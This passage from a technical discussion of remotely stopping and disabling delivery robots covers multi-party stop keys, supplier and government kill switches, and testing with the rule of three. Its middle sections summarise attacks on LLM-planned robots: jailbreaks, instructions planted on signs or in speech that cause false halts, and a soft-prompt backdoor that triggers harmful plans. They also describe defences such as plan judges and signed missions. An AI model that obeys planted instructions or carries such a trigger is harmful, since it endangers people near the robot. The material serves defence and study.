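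The calculation also assumes that capturing one holder's key doesn't make it easier to capture another's. In a real company, the five holders may use the same model of phone and the same help desk for password resets. If there is a 0.5% chance per year that one attack captures all five keys, the yearly chance of forgery rises from 0.008% to about 0.51%, roughly 65 times as high. Adding more holders who share these weaknesses can't bring it below 0.5%.

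Shared staff have a similar effect. If one administrator can access two of the five accounts, an attacker who compromises that person needs only one more key. If the administrator also has a 2% chance of being compromised, and is the only way into those two accounts, the chance of forgery is 0.12%, the same as if the operator required two signatures out of three.

Stops become less available for the same reason. If all five holders receive requests through one messaging service that is down 1% of the time, the share of time when nobody can order a stop roughly doubles, to 1.8%.

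The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 even though several people had to approve each large transfer. The thieves did not need to steal a key because they had altered the approvers' web page to display a routine transfer while the approvers signed a different one. A robot operator could be vulnerable to the same attack if all five holders read orders on one internal web page. An altered page might display "stop robot 0417" while the holders signed an order to stop the whole fleet.

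Each holder's signing device should therefore work out what the order does from the message itself and show this on its own small screen. The operator should also buy the devices from at least two makers, use different administrators, and give one or two keys to people outside the company. Outsiders are harder to compromise in the same attack, but they know less about the fleet and may take longer to answer. Regular drills would show how long they take and give the operator its own figure to replace the assumed 10%.

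### The supplier as a possible attacker

All these precautions fail if the robot's manufacturer can replace the software that checks the signatures. A software update can disable a fleet or remove its lock, so anyone who can send updates also has every other power described in this section.

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. It tested them inside a mountain to shut out other signals. Yutong had access to its bus over the mobile network, including the battery and power supply systems, for software updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that the company could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever misused its access.

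Staff could take the Yutong bus offline by removing its SIM card. This would not suit the delivery robots, because their leases would run out while they were offline. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. The robot operator could do the same by routing updates through its own server. The lease timer already requires two signatures on its software, and one should come from the manufacturer and the other from the operator. Then neither the manufacturer nor an intruder at the operator could change the software alone.

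The second signature doesn't reveal a hidden function in software that the operator has approved. A large customer could ask for the source code and build the program from it to check that the result matches what the manufacturer signed. It could also buy the timer and the robot from different companies, so that both would have to cooperate in an attack.

In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list can't get the authorisation they need for import and sale. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported that officials were worried about hijacked controls and dangerous wireless updates, and about foreign companies that might cut off supplies or interfere with important robots when they chose. The officials cited UniPwn, the flaws that let outsiders take over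 Unitree's robots, as an example.

The FCC's rule exempts robots that the US military has approved and those that foreign companies make in the United States. It also lets companies keep importing models that already have authorisation, and owners can keep the robots they have. The rule may reduce American dependence on foreign suppliers in the long run, but it does nothing about robots already in use, and its restrictions depend on where a robot was made. Poor security led to UniPwn and let a Unitree cloud service give out robots' secret keys, and an American manufacturer could make the same mistakes. It would be better for a buyer to ask, as Ruter did, who can actually change or stop the machine.

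Governments can also act through a supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government said someone had bypassed one model's safeguards in a way that could help build a cyberweapon, but Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws.

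A robot maker could receive a similar order. If it could only stop all of its robots at once, complying with an order about one customer would disable other customers' robots too. Dividing a fleet into small groups that can be stopped separately therefore limits the damage from a lawful order as well as from a stolen key.

### Who should hold the switch

In the examples so far, the operator has held the power to disable the fleet. Politicians in Britain and the United States have been arguing about whether governments should have a similar power over AI systems. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Most of the debate concerns models in data centres, but robots raise the same questions.

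The manufacturer is often the first to understand a fault, and it can reach robots whose operators have gone bankrupt or sold them. It may also have better security staff than a small customer such as the Texas dealership. But a manufacturer that can disable every robot it has sold is a far more attractive target for attackers than any one operator. It may also be tempted to disable robots to keep out rival repairers, which Newag denied doing in Poland.

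The owner or operator loses money from a false stop and is most likely to know what a robot is doing when the order arrives. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the US government, as the user of mission-essential AI, should have the contractual and technical authority to stop the system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and keep operating if its relationship with the supplier breaks down. But operators have a reason to wait for more evidence before stopping a dangerous robot, because it may still be earning $200 a day.

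A government could step in when both the manufacturer and the operator refuse to act. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that British peers have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Goryachev reports that a US bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

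The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a British version with detailed checks in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems it runs, after a security or operational failure that AI helped cause and that posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report the order and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to maintain secure channels for receiving orders and hold regular drills. If officials stepped in to enforce the rules, for example by turning systems off themselves, the company could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation. A robot law could copy most of this, although seven days is a long time for a mistaken shutdown to last.

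The British government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" in September 2026, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It reasoned that blocking access to a model in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). In October, however, it proposed powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

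The government's objection is much weaker for robots. A model that people in Britain can't reach may still cause harm from a server abroad, but a delivery robot in Leeds can only hurt people nearby, and disabling it ends that danger wherever its manufacturer is based.

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen raise a different objection that does apply to robots. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), they argue that a compulsory switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure. A single government key for every robot in the country would be the most valuable key an attacker could steal, and the caps and separate groups that protect one fleet would offer little protection if that key overrode them.

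Legal authority is also useless without a working mechanism. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also found that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Cutting power to robots is harder still, because each one carries its own battery and moves around.

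Officials also need to know whom to call. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that the organisation with technical control of a switch may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. They recommend responding to each incident with the least disruptive action that would end it. For a single robot that keeps bumping into people, that means calling the operator.

For the delivery fleet, sharing control among several parties seems better than giving it to one, but only for orders that stop many robots. The operator should be able to stop a few robots on its own, because nobody else can react to a theft within five seconds. A fleet-wide stop could require three of five keys, with two held by the operator and one each by the manufacturer, the regulator and an independent safety body. The operator would need one other party's signature to stop its own fleet. The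 other three parties could together order a stop that the operator opposed, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator could do so alone.

A fleet-wide stop would be unavailable more often unless the outside bodies kept someone on duty at night. If the regulator and the safety body were each unreachable half the time, and the other holders still 10% of the time, then 8% of the time too few holders would be reachable to order a stop, compared with 0.9% in the original example. The operator's two officers could keep the robots paused until a third holder answered.

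Sharing the keys protects the operator from its manufacturer better than from its government. If the manufacturer, the regulator and the safety body are all in one country, its government may be able to compel all three to sign. Moving the safety body's key to a foreign institution would make this harder, but the regulator may refuse to let that institution help decide whether robots run on local streets.

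## Robots controlled by hosted models

The five key-holders can stop the delivery fleet, but they don't control the hosted model that plans its work. The company that runs the model can change or withdraw it, and anyone who can influence the model's plans can misdirect robots without defeating a lock. Cutting off access to the model would also disable some robots, because they can't do anything useful without its plans, but it wouldn't disable others.

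### Stolen accounts and altered traffic

The fleet server identifies itself to the model's provider with an API key, a secret string that works like a password for programs. A thief who copies the key can't steer the robots with it, because they take commands from the fleet server, but can use up the account's allowance. Suppose the provider accepts 30,000 requests an hour from the account, and the 1,000 robots need 20 plans an hour each, or 20,000 in all. If the thief sends another 40,000 requests an hour and the provider answers the same share of the thief's requests as of the fleet's, the fleet gets 10,000 plans an hour, half of what it needs. The provider may also suspend the account for misuse, which would stop the fleet from getting any plans.

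If every robot carried the same API key and called the provider directly, a thief could read the key out of one stolen robot, and the operator would have to replace it in all the others. The key should stay on the fleet server. Each robot then needs only its own credential for that server, and the operator can cancel that credential when someone reports the robot stolen.

Encryption protects messages between the fleet server and the provider, as long as the server checks that it has reached the real provider, but other parts of the route may be less secure. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that someone who intercepts a task on its way to the fleet server can add an instruction that reads like part of the task. They also describe how instructions can bypass the fleet server through outside sources, which some hosted models can consult while planning. The provider's computers fetch this material,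 so the operator can't inspect it before it affects the plan. An operator that doesn't need this feature should turn it off.

### Instructions in the robot's surroundings

The best-known early attacks on robots of this kind were jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked three systems at the University of Pennsylvania: a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled Clearpath robot that used GPT-4o to plan, and a Unitree Go2 that used GPT-3.5. All three refused harmful requests made directly. An automated search for better wording often had a 100% success rate, and Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that it took only days. Those models are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

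A jailbreaker has to be able to give the robot instructions, but other attackers may only need to put words where the robot will see or hear them. In *Misleading Environmental Text Poses Security Risks for AI-Enabled Robots, Researchers Find*, van der Hoeven reports that researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found that the models in delivery robots, drones and self-driving cars can take writing on signs and posters as instructions. As with Poland's radio-stop signal, nothing establishes who gave the order.

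Attackers can also make a robot stop unnecessarily by planting words in its input. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated a household robot that received a picture of the room and a transcript of nearby speech. They added short safety warnings to the transcript, which gave the model no reliable way to tell who had spoken. With the five most effective warnings and no defence, four models halted the robot in 68% of trials on average.

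Telling the models to distrust audio input cut the average to 12%, but they then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen3-VL mostly kept acknowledging the warnings instead of halting, so the robot did no useful work in 98% of the attacked trials. Requiring two warnings wouldn't help much either, because both could come from one loudspeaker. GPT-5-Nano halted in 69% of trials when it received the same warning twice and in 97% when it received two different ones, apparently because it treated them as independent evidence.

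These results come from a simulation, and a microphone on a noisy street might miss many of the words. The results are still a good reason to handle spoken stops outside the model. A small program on the robot could recognise the word "stop" and pause the robot for ten seconds, with a limit on repeated pauses like the one on the traffic wardens' handset. Steinberg and Gal also recommend safeguards outside the model, such as hardware interlocks and checks on who is speaking, but did not test any.

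### A hidden trigger

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes three ways to put one into a robot: misleading examples in the model's instructions, a tampered component from a supplier, and tampering during training.

A team from Binghamton University demonstrated a backdoor of the last kind at IROS, a major robotics conference, in autumn 2026. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the hosted model or the robot. The attack instead targets the soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts a general model to one company's robots and is sent with each request. An attacker can plant the backdoor in the soft prompt by supplying its training data or by having access to the place where the company trains it. Inspecting the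 hosted model would not reveal the backdoor, because the attack leaves that model unchanged.

The team tested seven openly available models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. One training example in ten was malicious. When the trigger was present, the planners produced every step of the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without it, they behaved normally in at least 99.4% of cases. The backdoor did not make one model less useful in a household simulator, where its plans achieved their goals 70.7% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the clean version. In a demonstration, a request to serve an apple led a real robot arm to use a toy knife on a toy hand.

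An operator that tested such a planner on ordinary deliveries would therefore find nothing wrong. Adding random words to the requests might work better. Unrelated words set off the harmful behaviour up to 2.5% of the time in experiments with 10 triggers, and up to 1.6% of the time with 20. If those rates held for each word independently, a tester who tried 100 words would have an 80 to 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan. A backdoor with fewer triggers might be harder to find this way.

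Most commercial providers accept text, images and sound but not a customer's soft prompt, so this exact attack would not work on them. But many let customers train a private version of a model on their own examples, and someone who supplied those examples could probably plant a backdoor in much the same way. The delivery operator should know where its training data came from and keep a signed copy of the version it tested.

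The same group has proposed a defence called PROTEA, in which a second model judges each plan before the robot carries it out (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026). The group presented both papers at the conference, according to *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026). The researchers built a test set from 750 harmless household plans by inserting harmful steps, sometimes spread far apart. In the simplest version, where the judge read the whole plan at once, six models each caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans.

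Judging one step at a time helped the weaker models but made some stronger ones too suspicious. With Grok-3-mini as the judge, the share of flagged plans that were actually harmful fell from 93% to 69%. Some false alarms were for steps that were merely wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels.

Newer models would probably be better judges. But a judge that caught 99% of harmful plans would still miss one in a hundred, and an attacker may be able to try hundreds of times. A judge is worth having as a filter, but it can't replace a stop command, which has to work even when the judge doesn't flag the plan.

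### Missions that the model cannot change

A plan can also be safe but unauthorized. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that is taking medicine to Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The new route is safe, so a program that checks for collisions would allow it, even though nobody with authority has changed the destination.

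Their system, AuthGuard-R, checks the model's proposals against a mission signed in advance:

1. Software turns the operator's request into a list of permitted actions, objects, places and limits, with an expiry time and the identity of one robot. The operator confirms the list and signs it.
2. The model proposes an action.
3. A conventional program with fixed rules compares the action with the signed mission and rejects anything outside it.
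4. A separate safety check decides whether the action is physically safe at that moment. The robot acts only if both checks accept.

The model can take the notice into account when it plans, but the destination stays the same until the operator signs a new mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava planted instructions in 240 trials, 120 with each of two planning models. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an action outside the mission in 23 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download, did so in 86. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these actions. In a separate test of 11 physically safe but unauthorised actions, the safety check alone accepted all 11, and the two checks together accepted none.

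The evidence that AuthGuard-R allows legitimate work is much weaker. It accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test, but a system that wrongly blocked one in five would still accept all seven 21% of the time. The trials also stopped at the planning stage, without a robot or a full simulator. A delivery operator would need to run thousands of ordinary jobs to find out how often the system wrongly blocks them.

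AuthGuard-R also depends on someone writing the mission correctly. In an early trial, the mission let the robot return to base but left out the condition that its battery must be low. The program accepted a return the researchers had not intended, and rejected the same action once they added the condition.

For the delivery fleet, a mission could specify the robot, the parcel, the address and the streets the robot may use. This would limit what a planted sign or a hidden trigger could make the robot do. It would not stop a thief, who could remove AuthGuard-R by replacing the main computer, so the operator still needs the lock in the motor drives.

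### When the provider changes the model or fails

Unannounced model updates also matter, given the difference between the two models in the AuthGuard-R trials (19% against 72%). If a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name, the robots may respond differently to the same planted sign. Secure boot can't detect the replacement because nothing on the robot has changed. Two versions of one model will usually differ less than two unrelated models, but the operator's test results apply only to the version it tested.

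Many providers let customers choose a dated version of a model and keep it until the provider retires it. The operator should do this and also run the same 500 test tasks every night. If the model normally fails 10 and one night fails 25, something has probably changed, even if the provider hasn't announced a change. The operator can then return to an earlier version or keep the robots at their depots while engineers investigate.

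A provider's failure is harder to contain, because one company may run the planner for hundreds of fleets. If its service is down 0.5% of the time, each fleet loses its planner for about 44 hours a year, and all of them lose it at the same time. An equally reliable second provider would cut this to 13 minutes a year if the two failed independently. If one outage in ten affected both, for example because they rent space in the same data centre, each fleet would still lose its planner for more than four hours a year.

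A provider can also withdraw a model deliberately, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 to comply with a US government order. A robot operator that used either model as a planner would have lost it because of a dispute unrelated to robots.

Losing the model affects all 1,000 delivery robots, but the operator allows at most 50 false stops from a single fault. The robots should therefore pause rather than enter the stopped state when they lose the model, and resume by themselves when it returns. If they entered the stopped state, two officers would have to approve 1,000 releases after every long outage.

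### What keeps running without the model

Suppose the operator, or the provider, withdraws the model on purpose to disable a robot. The effect depends on which decisions the model was making:

| What the hosted model does | What continues after its withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Chooses each movement | About a second of queued movements, and onboard balance |
| Chooses among skills stored on the robot | The current skill and any queued after it, often for minutes |
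| Interprets speech | Anything the user can start in another way |
| Plans difficult jobs, with a smaller model on board for the rest | Most routine work |

Withdrawing access to a hosted model stops a robot fastest when the model chooses every movement. If the model sends 50 actions at a time and the robot performs 50 a second, each batch lasts one second. An arm will then usually hold its position, while a humanoid will keep its balance and may stand until its battery runs down. The motors still have power while the robot is idle, so any new command will move it.

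A stored skill lasts much longer. If the model's last instruction to a delivery robot was to walk to a depot 1 kilometre away, the robot can get there without further help, in about 11 minutes at 1.5 metres per second. It could also store plans for its regular routes and repeat them the next day. Engineers have good reasons to store plans, since this reduces the operator's bill and lets the robot deliver parcels during an outage, but it also makes withdrawing the model a less effective way to stop the robot.

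A thief may not need a planner, because a person could steer a delivery robot with a handheld controller and no model. A buyer who wanted a walking machine to carry tools around a farm might pay nearly as much for a robot without a planner as for one that could plan its own deliveries.

### A gun turret and a children's robot

In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected its voice model to a motorised rifle. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes the video that made the device famous, in which the developer announces that he is under attack from two directions and the rifle quickly aims and fires at nearby walls. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reports that OpenAI said it had identified the violation itself and told him to stop. The company revoked his API access, according to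 The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system*.

When OpenAI cut off the developer's access, he lost the model that gave the device a cheery voice and interpreted his commands, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* (2025). He presumably still had a gun that a computer could aim. Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI* reports that he had shown a sentry gun that could turn and fire by the previous November, before the video with OpenAI's model drew attention. His videos showed only blanks and simulated lasers. He could have looked for another company's speech software, but none of these reports mentions whether he did.

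This case was also unusually easy for OpenAI to detect because the developer had published a video of himself breaking its rules. A provider normally receives text, images or sound from a customer's server. It may not know that a robot is involved, and it is even less likely to know that the robot has been stolen.

Moxie was a talking companion robot for children that cost about $800 and relied on language models in the cloud. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was shutting down after a funding round fell through, and warned families that the robot would stop working when the cloud service ended. The motors and screen were undamaged, but people had bought the robot for conversation. Embodied later released software that let owners with enough skill and patience run a replacement server themselves.

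So withdrawal left the gun's machinery working but took away most of what Moxie's owners had paid for. A technically skilled owner could still get Moxie talking again, and so could a thief with the same skill. Withdrawal most reliably stops ordinary customers, who have done nothing wrong and don't know how to replace a server.

### Substitutes for a withdrawn model

A user who loses one model has three main alternatives.

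The quickest way for an operator to replace a hosted model is to switch to another provider. If the operator already has an account with a second company, the fleet server can switch within seconds. Otherwise, engineers have to rewrite the instructions that describe the robot's skills and test the new model's plans, which might take days or weeks. A provider that cuts off a dangerous customer therefore only delays that customer, unless other providers agree to do the same. Sharing the names of banned customers would make such an agreement more effective, but a customer banned by mistake could then lose access to other providers too.

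An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, removes the need for a provider, and nobody can withdraw a copy once it is downloaded. Chepuri and Srivastava ran one such model, Qwen2.5 7B, on their own computer. A copy compressed to half a byte for each of its roughly 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

The replacement may also be less safe. If the operator of a robot loses access to Claude Haiku 4.5 and replaces it with Qwen2.5 7B, the AuthGuard-R results suggest that planted instructions will mislead the robot nearly four times as often. Withdrawing a model to prevent harm could therefore leave the robot operating with a worse planner. This is a reason to prefer a physical stop when one is available, though it doesn't justify continuing to serve a customer who builds weapons.

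The third alternative is a model on the robot itself. Google announced one, Gemini Robotics On-Device, in June 2025 and offered it to selected testers first. According to Google, developers could adapt it to a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. Such a model keeps working after the provider closes the customer's account, unless the provider has added its own lease. Even with a lease, the robot has to load the working model into memory, where an attacker who controls the robot's computer might be able to copy it.

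For a criminal group, substituting another model is cheaper than attacking hardware. Suppose the delivery robots were disabled only by the loss of their hosted model, and a group spent $20,000 adapting an open-weight planner to them. At a gain of $4,500 per robot, the group would start to profit with the fifth robot. If the robots had locked motor drives and the group had to replace the robots' electronics, it would have to steal 134 to profit.

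Honest operators also want substitute models, because they keep the fleet working when a provider fails. But the better the substitutes are, the less effective withdrawing the hosted model is as a way to disable a robot. An operator can have both reliable planning and reliable disablement only if the two are separate, so that the robot can use any model while its lease is valid but can't move once the lease lapses, whichever model it uses.

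Withdrawal remains useful as an extra measure. The fleet server can stop planning for a robot as soon as someone reports it stolen, at no cost and with no new hardware. It can also record where the robot's requests come from, which may help the police find the robot. If the model itself is the problem, for example after a bad update, withdrawing it is the right response, and the operator doesn't need to lock the robots.

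### Keeping the model away from the stop

The stop command should travel from the officers to the lease timer without passing through a model. A model may misread the command, take too long to respond or be unavailable. It might also interfere with the stop, either by mistake or because stopping conflicts with its task.

On safety in general, Feng and colleagues argue that checking a model's text doesn't establish whether the resulting action is safe for a particular machine in particular surroundings. An instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. They recommend adding hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands while the robot is running.

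The model still has to be able to ask for things. For the delivery fleet, the permissions could be:

| Action | May the model request it? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to an address | Yes | The signed mission and the safety check |
| Pause for a few seconds | Yes | The robot's controller, immediately |
| Disable a robot that seems faulty | Yes, as a report | An officer |
| Renew a lease | No | The renewal server, at the timer's request |
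| Release a stopped robot | No | Two officers |
| Replace keys or the timer's software | No | The operator and the manufacturer |

The model can request movement, but it can't renew the permission the robot needs to move. If it could, anyone who misled the model might keep a stolen robot running even after the operator had added it to the disablement list.

Engineers can easily undermine a table of permissions by accident. For example, if the model can call tools on the fleet server to look up addresses, and the same server signs leases, a tool with more access than it needs could let the model renew leases. The renewal server should be a separate machine that accepts only requests from timers and officer-signed changes to the disablement list. AI agents that help maintain the operator's computers should have no access to it either.

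The operator also has to decide what the robots do when they lose the model but can still reach the fleet server:

| Time without a new plan | What the delivery robot does |
|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | Finishes the current step, such as crossing a road |
| 10 seconds to 2 minutes | Waits at the side of the pavement while the server tries the second provider |
| Over 2 minutes | Walks to the depot by a stored route that its signed mission allows |
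| No safe route | Sits with its motors unpowered and waits for a plan or a member of staff |

The operator should test the second provider's model on the same 500 tasks as the first before relying on it, and should apply the same mission check to its plans. Otherwise an attacker could take the better-protected model offline to force the fleet onto the weaker one.

Other robots need different rules for when the provider fails. A robot that is lifting a patient should hold still at once, as it would after a stop command, rather than finish its current step without guidance or walk away after two minutes. A drone can't wait in the air for the provider to recover, so it should land at the nearest site on a list stored before take-off.

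The delivery robots keep renewing their leases throughout, and a stop command or a lapsed lease overrides every row of the table.

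## Testing the mechanism and reading the results

The design for the delivery fleet depends on robots rejecting old messages, timers counting through a restart, and officers answering their phones at night. The operator should check all three before the first robot goes into service, and again after any change to the timer, the motor drives or the group of key-holders.

### Nine tests in order

Testing starts with an ordinary stop because the other tests rely on it. Tests that leave the robot's software and parts unchanged come next, followed by tests that alter them, and finally tests of the servers and staff.

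| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition | Usual sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary stop | Sends a signed stop to a walking robot | No current in the motors within 5 seconds, and none after a restart or a battery change | The robot confirms the stop but current still flows, or it stands up after the battery change |
| 2. Replayed command | Resends a stop and a release that the robot has already obeyed, before and after a restart | The robot rejects both and logs them | It rejects them at first but obeys after the restart |
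| 3. Blocked link | Keeps the robot in a shielded room for 25 hours | Motor power goes off at 6 hours, and the stopped state begins at 24 | The robot gets up when the link returns |
| 4. Clock set back | Sets the main computer's date back a week, 5 hours after the last renewal | Motor power still goes off at 6 hours | The time remaining jumps |
| 5. Old software reinstalled | Tries a signed version below the permitted minimum, using both the normal updater and the workshop's recovery tool | Both refuse it | The recovery tool accepts it |
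| 6. Part replaced | Fits a working motor drive from another robot | The drive stays off until a server approves the pairing | The joint moves at once |
| 7. Issuing server offline | Switches off the main renewal server, then the backup as well | The backup renews every lease. With both off, robots go home, sit down and resume when a server returns within 24 hours | The backup cannot sign because it needs a database on the main server |
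| 8. Key-holder absent | Asks two of the five holders not to answer, without warning the others, and requests a group stop | The other three sign within 15 minutes. With three absent, no order goes out | One person signs twice, using a colleague's device |
| 9. Release after a false stop | Stops one robot without telling its depot | Two officers release that robot only, and it is back at work within two hours | Nobody at the depot knows whom to call |

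Several of these tests end with the robot refusing something, which proves little by itself because a robot with a broken radio also ignores replayed commands. After each refusal, the tester should send a fresh, genuine command and check that the robot obeys it. Likewise, after the recovery tool refuses the old software, the tester should check that it installs the current version.

The tester should measure the motor current with a separate instrument, because a faulty or compromised computer can report a stop that has not happened.

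### The Athena trial

The most thorough published test of a robot's remote stop comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot with a wireless emergency stop built from about €83 of parts. A handheld sender transmits its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio systems and about 9 times a second over LoRa, which is slower but reaches further. If the robot receives no signal over any of the three links for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to its motors.

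The sender switched the emergency stop 1,000 times in each of five radio conditions. It used a wire from the robot's power board to measure when the voltage changed.

| Condition | Average delay and spread (ms) | Longest delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight, 12 m | 8 ± 3 | 29 |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 | 113 |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 | 62 |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 | 128 |
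| LoRa only, clear line of sight, 12 m | 249 ± 4 | 268 |

The pillar left the average delay at 8 milliseconds but made the longest delay almost four times as long. A supplier that published only averages would hide this. Even the longest delay, 268 milliseconds, is short for a machine of this speed. At its maximum of 1.5 metres per second, Athena travels 40 centimetres in that time, and 45 centimetres before the timeout acts.

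However, the delays are for power coming back on after a release. Fabian and colleagues did not time the power going off because the voltage takes a moment to drain from the measuring circuit after a cut, and because the timeout might have cut the power first. Their method gives a good estimate of the radio delay but doesn't show how quickly the motors lose power. They did not time the 300-millisecond timeout either. They call the stop reliable throughout, but do not report how many switchings failed, if any.

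*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid is meant to stand still if safety messages stop arriving. Its motors stay powered so that it can balance. This would not count as stopped for the delivery fleet, whose stopped state requires unpowered motors.

### What no failures can prove

Suppose a robot fails to stop in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is below 5% and the robot passes every trial, the tester can rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

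If all 1,000 switchings in one of the Athena conditions succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, 3 robots in the 1,000-robot fleet would fail to respond to a recall.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Robots in 1,000 that might not stop |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 221 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

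A supplier that demonstrates 12 stops without a failure has shown that its method can work, but the true failure rate could still be more than one in five.

A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.47%. The tester should report the failure even if engineers have since fixed its cause. After a fix, the trial count restarts from zero because the earlier trials tested a different system.

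The five Athena conditions can be added together to give 5,000 trials, which would lower the limit to 0.06%, but only for a robot that spends its time in a similar mix of conditions. A delivery robot in a basement car park might fail far more often. The trials also need to cover different machines, since 1,000 stops of one robot provide little evidence about a loose connector in another. Ten stops on each of 100 robots would be a better use of the same effort.

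The rule of three also applies to false stops. The fleet's limit is one per 10,000 robot-days, so the operator needs 30,000 robot-days without a false stop to be 95% confident of meeting it. The full fleet accumulates that in 30 days, but a pilot with 50 robots would take 600 days.

A fleet that meets the limit could easily fail this test. If lost links cause 20 false stops a year, as the operator expects, the chance of a month without one is about 19%. A year's records are more informative. If the operator counts 20 false stops in a year, it can be 95% confident that the long-run rate is below about 29 a year, which is within the allowance of 36.

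### Why these figures don't apply to attackers

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble the trials. That is reasonable for rain, flat batteries and crowded radio channels, but not for attackers, who look for cases the trials missed.

The startup code on some Espressif chips did not check that the numbers in a signature were within the valid range. An attacker who knew about the missing check could forge a signature successfully every time. A tester who tried 1,000 random forgeries would almost certainly have seen the chip reject them all, and might have concluded that at most 0.3% of forgeries could succeed.

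Timing creates the same problem. Suppose a robot fails to retain a stop command if it loses power during one particular millisecond of the second after the command arrives. A tester who cuts the power at random moments in that second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting that millisecond on each attempt, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the fault. A tester who starts when the command arrives and makes each cut half a millisecond later than the last would find it within 2,000 attempts. A thief who has read about the fault could build a device that cuts the power at the right moment.

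Resistance to attack is better measured by how long skilled attackers work without defeating the lock. The operator can give outside specialists several robots and the full documentation, and record the hours they spend. Suppose they fail after 500 hours at $100 an hour, or $50,000 of work. A criminal group could recover that amount by unlocking 12 stolen robots at a gain of $4,500 each. If the operator fears a group that could steal 100 robots and gain $450,000, it would want to see about 4,500 hours of failed attacks. Even then, a luckier team or a better AI tool might succeed sooner.

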